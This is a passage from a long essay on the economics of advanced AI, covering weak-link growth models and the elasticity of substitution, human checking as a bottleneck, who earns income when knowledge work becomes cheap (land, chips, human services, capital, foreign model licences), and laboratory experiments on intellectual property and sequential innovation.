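The same reasoning applies to the economy as a whole. In 1967 the American economist William Baumol observed that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while those that improve slowly take up more of it. Aghion, Jones and Jones combine this observation with automation in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* and conclude that growth may be limited "by what is essential and yet hard to improve".

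Jones and Tonetti call such tasks weak links. The idea goes back to Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" theory, named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Thousands of other parts worked, but they couldn't make up for the failed seals.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can replace another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential. A restaurant with unlimited recipes and a perfect booking system still needs a person or machine to cook. If σ is 1 or more, enough of one task can make up for a shortage of any other, so unlimited output of a single task would make total output unlimited. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3 in the March 2026 version of their paper. They rely on studies of how easily capital replaces labour, most of which give values between 0.3 and 0.7, and in their model such values are an upper limit for σ.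 They also point to the falling share of income that goes to computers, which is what we would expect if σ were below 1.

Within a single task, people and machines are perfect substitutes in the model, and a firm switches to the machine as soon as it is cheaper. The two cost the same at that moment, so the firm gains only later, as machines improve faster than people. In US private business since 1950, machines have improved faster by an average of at least 3.6 percentage points a year. At that rate, a machine that matches a worker today will be twice as productive as the worker in about 19 years. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, the country would have missed at least 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023.

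### What unlimited output would be worth

Suppose AI made the output of some tasks unlimited and left everything else as it was. To find the gain, divide all tasks into two groups. Let U be the output of the tasks that are about to become unlimited, V the output of the rest, and Y total output. In the weak-links model,

Y^ρ = aU^ρ + bV^ρ, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

and a and b are fixed weights. In a competitive market, each group's share of total income equals its term's share of the right-hand side. If the tasks in U earn a share s, the other tasks earn 1 − s, so

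bV^ρ = (1 − s)Y^ρ

Now let U grow without limit while V stays the same. Because σ is below 1, ρ is negative, and the term aU^ρ shrinks to zero. New output, Y′, depends only on the other tasks:

Y′^ρ = bV^ρ = (1 − s)Y^ρ

Solving for the ratio of new output to old gives

Y′/Y = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

When σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1 and output is multiplied by 1/(1 − s). Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP, so unlimited output of everything software does today would multiply GDP by 1/0.98, an increase of about 2%. If those tasks accounted for 50% of GDP, GDP would double. The table gives the multiple for other shares and other values of σ.

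| Share of income earned by the unlimited tasks | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33% | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 3.2 | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

As the share nears 100%, the gain grows without limit for any σ above zero, and most of it comes at the very end. With σ at 0.5, raising the share from zero to 50% doubles output, while raising it from 90% to 99% multiplies output by ten. At low values of σ, though, ordinary tasks severely limit output even when they make up only 1% of the total.

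Forecasts that use this formula therefore depend heavily on σ. Jones's essay for the Summer 2026 issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* considers AI that replaces all cognitive labour, which it counts as half of the economy's inputs. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a blog post by the journal's managing editor, GDP would rise by 19%. The formula gives that figure when σ is 0.2, but gives a doubling of GDP when σ is 0.5.

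The formula also assumes that every other input stays in place, but people whose tasks AI had taken over would look for other work. If all the displaced workers and equipment could move to the remaining tasks and were equally productive there, output would rise by a further factor of 1/(1 − s). For tasks worth half of GDP, with σ at 0.5, output would then quadruple instead of doubling. An accountant needs time to retrain as an electrician, so the actual gain would probably fall between doubling and quadrupling, and rise as people retrained.

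### Simulating the next decades

The formula compares two moments without tracing the path between them, so Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which new ideas speed up automation and automation speeds up the search for ideas. In one run, machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have in private business since 1950. In a faster run, machines in every industry improve as quickly as those in the computer industry, where the gap was 9.5 points. The figures have changed with each version of the work.

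| Version | Historical pace: income above trend in 2040 | Historical pace: income above trend in 2060 | Computer-industry pace: annual growth in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, 15 January 2026 | 4% | 19% | – |
| Jones and Tonetti, 29 March 2026 | 3% | 13% | Nearly 10% |
| Jones, slides of 1 May 2026 | 4% | 15% | 13% |

At the historical pace, annual growth in the March version rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075. Jones and Tonetti tried three assumptions about the distant future: machines eventually do every task, people always keep 3% of tasks, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. The three paths look the same for the first 75 years. In *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of their February talk, Balsinde (2026) reports that full automation would make income infinite in about two centuries.

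At the computer-industry pace, growth in the March version passes 6% by 2030, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In the May slides, income in this case ("Moore's Law everywhere") is 3.2 times its trend level in 2040. The model contains no land, energy or raw materials that could run short, so infinite income is a sign that its equations are no longer a useful guide.

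The two cases differ so much because they fall on opposite sides of the eightfold threshold. In the model's long run, a doubling of ideas raises output about sevenfold at the historical pace and about seventyfold at the computer-industry pace. Even in the fast case, the explosion takes about 40 years to arrive after the simulation starts in 2020, because people still have to do the tasks that haven't been automated. Jones and Tonetti expect something between these two extremes. The fast case begins with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the average US rate over the past 150 years, so it is better read as a thought experiment than as a forecast.

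### How solid are the estimates?

The weakest part of the evidence is the estimate of how quickly firms automated tasks in the past, because it comes from a language model. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated each one at different dates. According to its answers, machines did about a third of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. The January version of the paper called this the key "weak link" in the results. The March version calls it a "heroic measurement" and warns on its first page that the numbers may change. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how consistent the answers are.

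If firms automated tasks at half the estimated rate, the minimum gap between machines and people in private business would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The true gap could still be large, but the data would no longer show that it is.

Another objection is that today's income shares don't capture new uses. In 1950, computing's share of income was almost zero, so the formula would have valued unlimited computing at almost nothing. Computers have since taken over work in banks, shops and hospitals that nobody then thought of as computing. Similarly, the 2% figure covers only what software does now. If better software could also draft contracts and run warehouses, the formula would need a much larger share.

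The simulations partly address this objection, because machines take over more tasks as time passes, but the list of tasks never changes. Jones and Tonetti treat a new technology as a new way to do an old task, as when a GPS-guided tractor tills soil that farmers once tilled with an ox and plough. This description works well for farming but less well for, say, a video call with a doctor on another continent. They report that a version with entirely new goods gave many of the same predictions.

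Other critics expect the weak links to disappear much sooner. The blogger behind Bayesian Investor predicts annual growth of at least 30% by 2040, with robots about as capable as a typical worker by around 2030. The blogger notes that the historical data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work likely to need people for several decades, including rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and calming a patient with dementia at night. The blogger expects machines to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks matter for growth. This depends on machines' physical skills improving as fast as their cognitive ones have, which is a much bigger assumption than further progress in software. The blogger also accepts that other weak links, such as energy, would remain after human labour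 stopped limiting growth.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that the model leaves out much of what is distinctive about AI. It has a single stock of ideas that improves machines at every task in the same proportion, whereas real inventors have most to gain from working on whatever is holding production back. If a shortage of electricians delayed every building project, for example, a wiring robot would be very valuable. The model also does not separately account for AI that improves AI. Coey suggests adding digital workers, whose numbers could grow with investment. They would ease the shortage of human labour, but only for tasks they can do.

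Faster AI progress wouldn't necessarily settle these arguments. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how fast AI will improve. In the weak-links model, that is largely a disagreement about σ and about which tasks AI would leave to people.

### Checking as the last weak link

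People might still have to check AI's work. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Christian Catalini and his co-authors argue that once AI makes most work cheap to do, people's capacity to check it will limit growth. Suppose a law firm has four people who draft contracts and one who reviews them, and it completes ten contracts a week. AI then takes over the drafting. The firm can complete fifty a week if the four drafters can also review, but if they can't, it still completes ten, however many drafts AI produces. The shortage of reviewers could get worse, since lawyers usually learn to review contracts by drafting them.

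The firm could send out contracts without a review, but a single bad clause can cost more than the contract is worth, much as the failure of one seal destroyed *Challenger*. Jones argues that weak links may delay AI's benefits but bring its harms sooner, because damaging one link can be enough to break the chain. One of his examples is someone using an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system.

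But AI can also do some of the checking. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 contracts contain a serious mistake, and an AI reviewer flags 45 of those along with 55 sound ones. At $300 a contract, having a lawyer read only the flagged ones costs $30,000 instead of $300,000, but five faulty contracts get through. If each missed mistake costs $10,000, the firm still spends far less than it would on a full review, but if each costs $100,000, the full review would have been cheaper. The firm also needs to know how many mistakes the AI misses, since a reviewing model may overlook the same ones as the drafting model. It can only find out by having someone read a sample of the contracts the AI passed.

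Formal proof can greatly reduce the human work needed for checking. In the programming language Lean, for example, a computer can verify every step of a mathematical proof. Checking another proof takes some computing time instead of hours of an expert's work, and any number of people can use the same checking program. Programmers can also use formal proof to show that software meets its specification. Somebody still has to read the theorem or specification to confirm that it matches what they meant, but it is usually far shorter than the proof.

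Most work has no such specification. Nobody can write down in advance everything that would make a contract fair or a treatment right for a particular patient. Checking is therefore likely to hold back law and medicine much more than mathematics and some kinds of programming, because in law and medicine it partly depends on seeing how things turn out. A new drug, for example, has to go through trials in patients however quickly AI designs it.

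## Distribution theory: who earns the income when knowledge work is cheap

The owner of whatever limits output can usually charge a lot for it. Many people therefore expect that as AI makes knowledge work cheap, income will move to the owners of things whose supply can't expand, such as land. A household that spends $3,000 less a year on lawyers, accountants and tutors has $3,000 more a year to bid for a home near a good school. Its neighbours do too, and the number of homes near the school hasn't changed, so landlords may end up with most of the saving.

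### When cheaper goods raise the rent on land

Landlords gain only if people spend less on the goods that AI makes cheap. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, works out this condition in a model with three goods: an automated good that gets cheaper as technology improves; a good in fixed supply, like land; and a basic resource that people can either enjoy directly or use to make the automated good.

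Suppose people start with M units of the basic resource. Making X units of the automated good at a cost of q each uses up qX, which leaves M − qX to enjoy directly. Song assumes that people divide the rest of their spending between land and the basic resource in the ratio β to γ. With S plots of land at a rent of p each, total rent is therefore

pS = (β/γ)(M − qX)

Suppose M is 100 and β equals γ. At first, each unit of the automated good takes 1 unit of the resource to make and people buy 60, so rent is 40. Technology then cuts the resource needed per unit to 0.1. If people now buy 200, they use only 20 units of the resource, and rent doubles to 80. If they buy 600, they use 60 units as before, and rent stays at 40. If they buy 800, the rise in use, which economists call a rebound, more than cancels the saving, and rent falls to 20.

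The outcome depends on how quickly people get enough of the automated good. In the simplest version of the model, where everyone is alike, rent rises if doubling a person's consumption of the good more than halves the value of one more unit. That is probably true of tax returns, since a household needs only one a year however cheap they get. It is much less obvious for software or medical research, where lower costs may lead people to start projects nobody could afford before.

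The model's main limit is that its automated good is cheap but rival, like an AI model's answers and unlike copies of a program. Song notes that extending it to a non-rival good would also require accounting for intellectual property or public provision. Most of the resources used to produce a program go into the first copy. If AI cuts the cost of writing a program by 90% and developers write ten times as many, they use the same amount of resources as before, so people have no more left to spend on land, however many users each program has.

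Song also assumes competitive prices and a single good in fixed supply. In practice, cities can build upwards and households can move somewhere cheaper, and both would hold rents down.

Once people's consumption of the automated good has settled, each person's share of land use is a weighted average of their share of all other purchasing power and their share of land ownership. The weights are equal when β equals γ. In that case, suppose Ann has 70% of the other purchasing power and 30% of the land, and Ben has the reverse. Each uses half of the land. If the government then divides land ownership equally, Ann uses 60% and Ben 40%. Equalizing ownership makes land use less equal here because Ben's larger landholding had been making up for his smaller share of other purchasing power.

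### Why scarce chips may not earn a lasting rent

Song shows that a fixed stock of chips doesn't guarantee its owners a lasting rent, even though chips look a little like land, since factories take years to build and supply can't double quickly.

In one version of the model, firms combine the chips with other inputs to meet a fixed demand. As technology improves, firms need less of the other inputs. A firm rents an extra chip only to save on those inputs, so once it uses hardly any of them, an extra chip is worth almost nothing to it. If chips and other inputs have equal weight in production, each doubling of productivity cuts the rent on chips by three-quarters.

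In the other version, chips set a hard limit on output and customers want more than the limit. Suppose data centres can answer a million requests a day at a running cost of one cent each, and demand falls to a million only when the price reaches five cents. The chips then earn a rent of $40,000 a day. If technology cuts the running cost to zero without raising the limit, the rent rises to $50,000 a day.

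In Song's simulations, rent on chips falls from 64 to nearly zero in the first version and rises from 446 to 607 in the second. Whether chip owners keep their rent therefore depends on whether demand keeps up with capacity. A program that lets each chip handle twice as many requests relieves the shortage if people make the same number of requests, but not if they make three times as many.

### Services that people want from people

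Human time is in fixed supply too. Imas (2026), in *What will be scarce?*, expects spending to move towards what he calls the relational sector, meaning goods and services that people value partly because of who provides them. His examples include teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare, live performance and handmade clothes. He also describes how Starbucks automated more of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake, and began hiring more baristas per store.

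Two forces could push spending that way. One is Baumol's cost disease, which results from uneven productivity growth. Suppose a factory worker makes one lamp an hour, a barber gives one haircut an hour, and both earn $20 an hour. If factory workers learn to make four lamps an hour and their pay rises to $80, barbershops will have to pay about $80 as well, or barbers will leave for the factory. The labour in a lamp still costs $20, but a haircut now costs $80, even though barbers work the same way as before. Someone who buys one of each now spends 80% of the total on the haircut, up from half.

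The other force is that people want different things as they get richer, even if prices stay the same. A family whose income doubles from $40,000 to $80,000 might raise its food spending only from $6,000 to $8,000, so food falls from 15% of its budget to 10%. *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, 2021) presents a model in which budget shares keep changing with income, estimated with data on households in the United States and India and on 39 national economies since the Second World War. Income effects explained most of the movement of activity between farming, manufacturing and services within countries. In a 2017 version of the paper, they explained over 75% of it.

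Imas combines the two forces. AI makes standard goods cheaper, which raises real incomes, and richer people spend a larger share of their money on things that depend on a human provider. If these are also hard to automate, their relative price rises and their share of spending grows further. In 2022, the richest fifth of US households spent about 4.3 times as much overall as the poorest fifth, and the gap was much wider for eating out, entertainment and education. Imas adds that people often want a thing more when others can't have it, an idea he has tested in experiments. He also says that such desires are hard to satisfy fully.

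There is better evidence on demand for services than on whether people would still choose a human if a good machine were available. Comin and colleagues show that rich countries spend more on services, but not that customers would refuse an automated version. Imas counts nearly 50 million Americans working in education, care, hospitality and similar fields. Many of them have those jobs partly because no machine can do the work yet, so the figure doesn't measure how many people would still pay for a human nurse or teacher if a machine could do the job.

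### Would labour keep a substantial share?

Imas claims only that labour's share of income will stay substantial, not that it will rise. In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought, 2026), the economist Philip Trammell also takes seriously the possibility that the share will stay substantial, but ends up doubting it.

Trammell starts with an example that favours labour. Let K be the quantity of machine-made goods per person and L the quantity of human services, and suppose people's satisfaction is

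u = 10(1 − e⁻ᴷ) + (1 − e⁻ᴸ)

Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human services only 1. But prices depend on the value of one more unit, which falls quickly as the quantity of machine-made goods (K) grows. With the quantity of human services (L) fixed at 1, labour receives 9% of spending when K is 1, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10. Even a mild taste for human services can eventually result in workers receiving nearly all income.

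The example assumes that machines only make more of the same goods. Trammell expects them to invent new ones as well, which would raise the limit on the satisfaction that machine-made goods can provide. If N replaces the limit of 10, the first term becomes N(1 − e^(−K/N)). If N then grows in step with K, labour's share falls from 9% when both are 10 to 1% when both are 100.

Trammell suggests that an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would soon have all the horses, cheese and yurts they wanted and would spend the rest of their income on singers. Instead, people invented new goods such as cars and telephones, and singers still receive a tiny share of income. In the United States, wages in arts, entertainment and recreation total less than 0.6% of GDP. Coca-Cola Original's share of the US soda market fell from more than half in 1940 to less than a fifth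 today because other companies kept introducing new drinks.

Human services also take up the customer's time. Trammell thinks many people who prefer a driverless taxi wouldn't take a taxi with a driver even if it were free. If machine entertainment becomes good enough, people could turn down free concert tickets because they would rather spend the evening on that entertainment.

Some of the income could also go to things other than labour. Land and historical artefacts are in limited supply, and some goods are valuable mainly because they help one side beat another. If a company's chance of winning a lawsuit depends on having more legal help than its opponent, both sides may keep spending heavily however cheap each hour of AI legal work becomes.

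Imas replies that Trammell is asking about the distant limit, while he himself is asking where jobs and spending go in rich countries as AI makes standard goods cheap. Trammell answered in the comments that new kinds of goods will keep arriving during that period too. Both rely on research by Joachim Hubmer, who found that richer US households spend more of their budgets on labour-intensive goods, but that labour's share of income has fallen anyway because new technology made production more capital-intensive. This supports Imas on what richer people buy and Trammell on the risk of predicting future spending from today's rich households, who can choose only from goods that exist now.

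### Wages can rise while labour's share vanishes

Trammell's essay is about labour's share of income and leaves open what happens to wages. The two can move in opposite directions. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) shows this for an economy in which AI can do any kind of work, given enough computing power. Restrepo uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean the know-how that makes this possible. Computing power in this economy is limited at any moment but keeps growing.

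Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as hospitality or crafts, which doesn't. AI eventually does all kinds of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, because a fixed human workforce would otherwise limit growth. Some supplementary work may stay entirely with people, but only where they do it for less than the computing would cost.

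If all work is bottleneck work and all workers are alike, output in the long run is

Y = A(Q + cH)

where Q is computing power, H is the number of workers, c is the computing power it takes to do one worker's job, and A is what a unit of computing power produces. Suppose a unit produces $5 an hour and matching one worker takes ten units. A worker then earns $50 an hour, because hiring her frees ten units for other uses. A hundred workers earn $5,000 between them. If the economy has 1,000 units of computing power, it produces $10,000 an hour, and labour's share is 50%. If it has 99,000 units, it produces $500,000. The workers still earn $5,000, but that is now only 1% of the total.

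The effect of better software on wages depends on how widely it applies. If it halves the computing power needed for one small occupation, pay in that occupation falls by about half. If it halves the computing power needed for every job, each unit of computing power also produces twice as much, and wages stay the same.

Restrepo also argues that total wages can't end up lower than they were before AGI. If they did, a representative group of workers could produce things the old way and add more to output than the rest of the economy lost by their leaving. In an efficient market, that gain wouldn't go unused. But the argument covers workers as a group, and some could still end up earning much less. A specialist may earn a large premium while hers is the last essential task that AI can't do, and lose it as soon as AI can.

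The argument also assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. Farmers who wanted to go back to the old methods would need land, and owners of automated farms or data centres might outbid them for it. Restrepo points out that wages and land rents together would still rise, but a farmer who rents her land could still be worse off.

His figures also suggest that labour's share might take a while to collapse. He cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second for a human brain and about 10²¹ for all the computers in the economy as of early 2023. Eight billion brains would therefore have 80,000 to 8 million times as much computing power as the computers. If the computers' total power doubled every year, they would catch up in 16 to 23 years. They could overtake people at actual work much sooner, though, because a program can do a task such as preparing a tax return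 without imitating a whole brain.

### When useful problems run short

Restrepo's economy always has another use for computing power. Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, considers what happens if those uses run out. Building on a model by Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs, he treats work as a supply of problems that somebody will pay to have solved, such as insurance claims. Suppose a solved claim is worth $100 and AI can settle 80% of claims on its own, so each claim it attempts is worth $80 on average. The income goes to whichever input is scarce.

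| | Owners of computing power | Owners of problems | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **More problems than computing power** | $80 per claim | Nothing | Pay for the computing power they save |
| **More computing power than problems, and AI can work alone** | Nothing | $80 per claim | Jobs only for people who can solve what AI can't |
| **More computing power than problems, but every job needs a person** | Nothing | Nothing | All the income |

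Garicano uses radiology to illustrate the last row. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, and within a year some models were beating radiologists on certain tests. Demand for radiologists and their pay have since reached record levels. Garicano attributes this to unusual cases and legal liability, which still keep a person involved in every scan.

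Firms can also create new problems for AI to work on, but somebody has to specify the job, supply the data, check the result and take responsibility for it. If this costs $30 per claim and the AI's attempt is worth $80, firms keep creating work until computing power runs short. Computing power then earns the remaining $50, and people's time has value because it saves computing power. If creating the work costs $90, nobody creates any, and the owners of existing problems collect the $80.

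Cheaper checking therefore makes more jobs worth creating, which raises the value of everyone's time. But if checking becomes reliable enough for AI to work alone, it also removes the need for a person in each job. The model doesn't determine which effect on workers is larger.

Some people lose in most of these cases even though the economy as a whole gains. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, describe two ways AI redistributes income. Innovators may earn a surplus from their inventions, and AI also changes wages and the prices of other inputs. If an AI tutor replaces private teachers, its developer may make a large profit, but teachers' pay falls whether or not the developer profits. Because total income rises, the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that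 under plausible conditions a government could arrange this with taxes that don't distort people's decisions. A tax on land comes close because the supply of land is fixed, whereas people can respond to a tax on machines by building fewer of them.

### Who owns the machines

If wages become a small part of total income, most of what people receive will depend on what they own. Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* starts from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that, without strong redistribution, wealth tends to concentrate for generations because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. They argue that machines needed workers to use them, just as a third hammer is of little use to a worker with two hands. As the rich bought more machines, the return on each machine fell and wages rose, which limited inequality.

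Robots that can do all the work would remove this check, because they could use the hammers themselves. Small differences in saving would then compound. Suppose two families both earn 10% a year on their wealth, but one reinvests 80% of that income and the other 20%. Their fortunes grow at 8% and 2% a year, so after fifty years the ratio of the first family's wealth to the second's is about 17 times what it was at the start.

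Ownership is already very unequal. In 2023 the richest 1% of US households held 54% of the publicly traded shares that households own, while the poorest half held 1%. Poorer families have much of their wealth in their homes, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to the production of robots or chips. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which has been to bring in modern equipment for underused workers to operate.

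Trammell and Patel conclude that a global and highly progressive tax on capital would be "essentially the only way" to stop inequality from becoming extreme. It would have to be global because owners can move capital by building their next factories abroad. Reinvested profits take more than a decade to double the capital in a low-tax country if returns are 5% a year, but only a year if returns are 100%. Trammell and Patel accept that the tax would slow growth. They have since added that a flat tax on consumption, paid out equally to everyone, would do less damage, but ownership of capital and the power that goes with it would still become concentrated.

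Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that they jump from a rising capital share to one of nearly 100%. Unless machines can replace people perfectly at everything, capital's share reaches 100% only if capital keeps growing without limit. New machines must then always earn enough to satisfy savers and cover depreciation. If savers want 3% a year and AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year, mostly because better hardware replaces it, new machines must always earn 33% a year. A shortage of land or energy could push the return below that, and capital's share might then settle at, say, 70%.

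Albrecht also argues that as long as wages still matter, workers would end up paying the capital tax. Suppose savers insist on earning 4% after tax, and the government takes half of all returns. Savers then build only machines that earn at least 8%. A machine that would have earned 6% is never built, so workers lose the higher pay it would have brought them, and the government collects no tax on it that could make up the loss. Robots that are easy to copy and move make savers more responsive to taxes, so the features that lead Trammell and Patel to expect extreme inequality also make their remedy more costly.

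This objection is strongest during a long transition in which people still earn most of their income from work. It is much weaker if wages have already shrunk to almost nothing, because people without capital would then lose little pay and would gain a transfer. The tax would still slow growth, and Albrecht mentions taxes on consumption or land as alternatives.

Ben Thompson doubts that ownership would matter so much. In *AI and the Human Condition*, published in his technology newsletter Stratechery, he argues that if robots can do everything, everyone can have all the goods and services they want, whoever owns the robots. He also finds it implausible that such capable AI would stay under human control and subject to today's property laws. Like Imas, he expects people to keep wanting things from other people, and so to keep creating work for each other.

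Thompson's point about abundance holds for things robots can make more of, but they can't make more homes near a good school. And someone with no wages and no capital would need some other claim on what the robots produce. Thompson expects property rights to change as things become abundant, which would also be a form of redistribution, but he doesn't say how it would happen.

### Taxing land, chips, data and models

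Albrecht's argument is about the return people need before they will build machines. Taxing rent above that level does less harm, but rent from land, chips, data and models takes different forms, so each needs a different tax.

Land is the easiest to tax because it can't move, but a tax can't raise more than the whole rent. Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources, excluding urban land, account for about 5% of world income. If Song's condition holds and people spend less on automated goods, land rents will grow, and so will the amount a government can collect. If people respond to lower prices by using much more AI, land rents may not grow.

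A government can tax the chips in a data centre where they are located, but much of their income is an ordinary return on their purchase price, and taxing that return discourages investment in more chips. Chips earn a rent above that return only during a shortage, when the economy most needs new capacity. They also lose value quickly, by 30% a year according to research that Trammell and Patel cite, so owners soon have a chance to build elsewhere.

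Income from data depends on who owns the data. If consumers own their data and sell it to many firms, as Jones and Tonetti recommend, the government can tax the proceeds like other personal income. If an AI company holds the data and uses it only to improve its own models, the data produces no separate income, and its value is reflected in what the company charges for those models.

The owner of a model earns rent by keeping others from copying the weights, and can collect that rent from firms in other countries. Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, simulates an economy that uses AI from a foreign company, much as Britain uses American models. The company charges local firms a licence fee, which they deduct from their taxable profits, so ordinary corporate tax does not apply to it. In the simulation, the fee comes to about 13% of national output. The company spends it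 on shares in local firms and ends up owning most of the country's capital.

| Policy | Revenue, as a share of output | Foreign share of the country's capital |
|---|---|---|
| No tax on AI or robots | 0% | 69% |
| 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5% | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7% | 51% |
| 30% tax on licence fees leaving the country, paid out to residents | 4.0% | 40% |

The robot tax is easy to collect but does little about the rent, because robots earn only an ordinary return in the main version of the simulation. If foreign companies also charge for the software that runs the robots, the rent roughly doubles, and a robot tax still doesn't capture it. A wealth tax on residents doesn't apply to foreign owners, but it works much better in the country where the AI company's owners live. The rent stays in that country and makes household wealth more unequal, and a 5% wealth tax roughly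 reverses the increase in inequality.

A tax on each token also targets rent poorly, because the number of tokens is a poor measure of the profit on them and a company can change how its software divides text into tokens. Wossnig's simulation doesn't include tokens, so it doesn't test this argument.

The figures depend heavily on assumptions. Wossnig sets the rent at a quarter of the value added by the knowledge-work side of the economy, based on studies of profit margins in other industries. The ranking of the policies stays the same when that share varies from 10% to 40%. The foreign takeover is less certain because it depends on the simulated company being able to spend its fees only on local assets. If the company instead took all its fees home as goods, it would end up owning none of the country's capital, though the country would invest less and produce about 30% less.

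The company may also respond to the tax. In one version of the simulation, it supplies less capable AI when it keeps less of the rent, and output falls by about a fifth. In another, it books its fees through a low-tax country, and revenue from the combined taxes falls from 7.6% to 5.3% of output. The rent may also be smaller than it looks, as it was for the programmer whose $50,000 of licence income included only $5,000 of surplus. A company that expects governments to tax away everything above its running costs has no reason to pay for training the next model.

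Governments could instead let competition remove the rent. If free models become good enough to replace the foreign company's, the company can no longer charge much above cost. In Wossnig's simulation, foreign ownership then falls from 69% towards zero without any tax. The government collects almost nothing, because the money stays with local workers and owners of capital instead of leaving as licence fees.

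## Controlled experiments on inventing, sharing and valuing information

Several arguments about information depend on how people behave. Arrow expected inventors to need exclusive rights, whereas Boldrin and Levine thought many could do without them. Imas expects people to keep paying for things that others can't have. Economists can test such claims in experiments by changing one rule at a time. Participants usually play for an hour or two and earn about the price of a meal, so the results are better evidence of how people respond to a rule than of how large the response would be in a real industry.

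### Inventing when anyone can copy

In an experiment that the economists Joy Buchanan and Bart Wilson published in 2014, participants could produce a rival good of known value or spend the time searching for valuable colours in a virtual studio, without being told the odds of finding one. Someone who found a colour could sell it to any number of people and still have it. In six groups, only the person who found a colour could sell it, while in six others anyone who had it could copy and resell it.

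People invented whether or not creators had exclusive rights. Creators made large profits with those rights, and copying was rampant without them. But the protected groups' advantage wasn't statistically significant in a test across all twelve groups (p = 0.20, meaning chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five).

Whether a group included someone willing to specialise in colours mattered more than protection did. One protected group had nobody like that. In one unprotected group, a participant found a colour worth 40 cents, boasted about it in the chat room and never sold it. With only six groups under each rule, a few individuals could easily decide the result, so protection may still have had a moderate benefit that the experiment was too small to detect.

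### When inventions build on one another

Protection can also hinder later inventors, who have to pay earlier ones. Brüggemann, Crosetto and colleagues (2015), in *Intellectual Property Rights Hinder Sequential Innovation*, measured this effect with a word game based on Scrabble. In Göttingen, Germany, 192 people played in groups of four for 25 rounds. Players bought random letters for 2 tokens each, slightly more than the average letter was worth. They could then make a new three-letter word or add one letter to an existing word. Either way, they earned the value of the whole word. In half of the groups, players could charge a fee to anyone who extended their words. Half of the groups under each rule could also chat. Players took home about €16 on average.

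Fees add up quickly along a chain of inventions. Suppose one player makes "cat", worth 5 tokens, and charges 60% of its value. A second player adds an h to make "chat", worth 9, pays the first player 3 tokens and keeps 6. The h is worth 4 tokens, and the second player charges 80% of that. A third player who adds an r to make "chart", worth 10, owes 3 tokens to the first player and 3.2 to the second, and keeps only 3.8. The third player may prefer to start a new word worth 5, even though "chart" would add 10 to the group's total.

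| Average per group | No fees, no chat | Fees, no chat | No fees, chat | Fees, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters bought | 85.5 | 84.3 | 80.0 | 81.4 |
| New three-letter words | 10.9 | 13.0 | 10.7 | 14.3 |
| Extensions of existing words | 49.3 | 43.3 | 45.3 | 38.5 |
| Value of words minus cost of letters, in tokens | 288 | 205 | 252 | 189 |

Without fees, groups produced 41% more value when they couldn't chat and 33% more when they could, though the second difference is less certain (p = 0.094). The prospect of earning fees led players to start more new words and build less on each. It didn't lead them to invest more, since they bought about as many letters under both rules. Players also built on their own words more often when there were fees. The share of extensions that built on a word the same player had started was over 30% with fees and about a quarter without, which is what one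 would expect in a group of four if nobody cared whose word it was.

Some of the damage came from players passing up good moves. Brüggemann and colleagues compared each move with the best and worst moves available to the player at that moment, after fees. On a scale from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, players who couldn't chat averaged 0.39 without fees and 0.32 with them. Chat didn't solve the problem, although players in one group used it to agree that a 20% fee was fair.

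Inventing without protection is easier in the game than it often is in practice. Players earned a word's full value immediately, whatever others did with it later. A software company, by contrast, earns most of its income from selling copies, and a pirate could take those sales. The experiment is good evidence that protection can hold back later inventors, but it doesn't test whether anyone would pay for an expensive first copy without protection. Other laboratory results are less striking. Brüggemann and colleagues cite an experiment by Dimmig and Erlei in which participants searched for a hidden best solution and patents made only a minor difference to research.

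### Rewarding discovery through share prices

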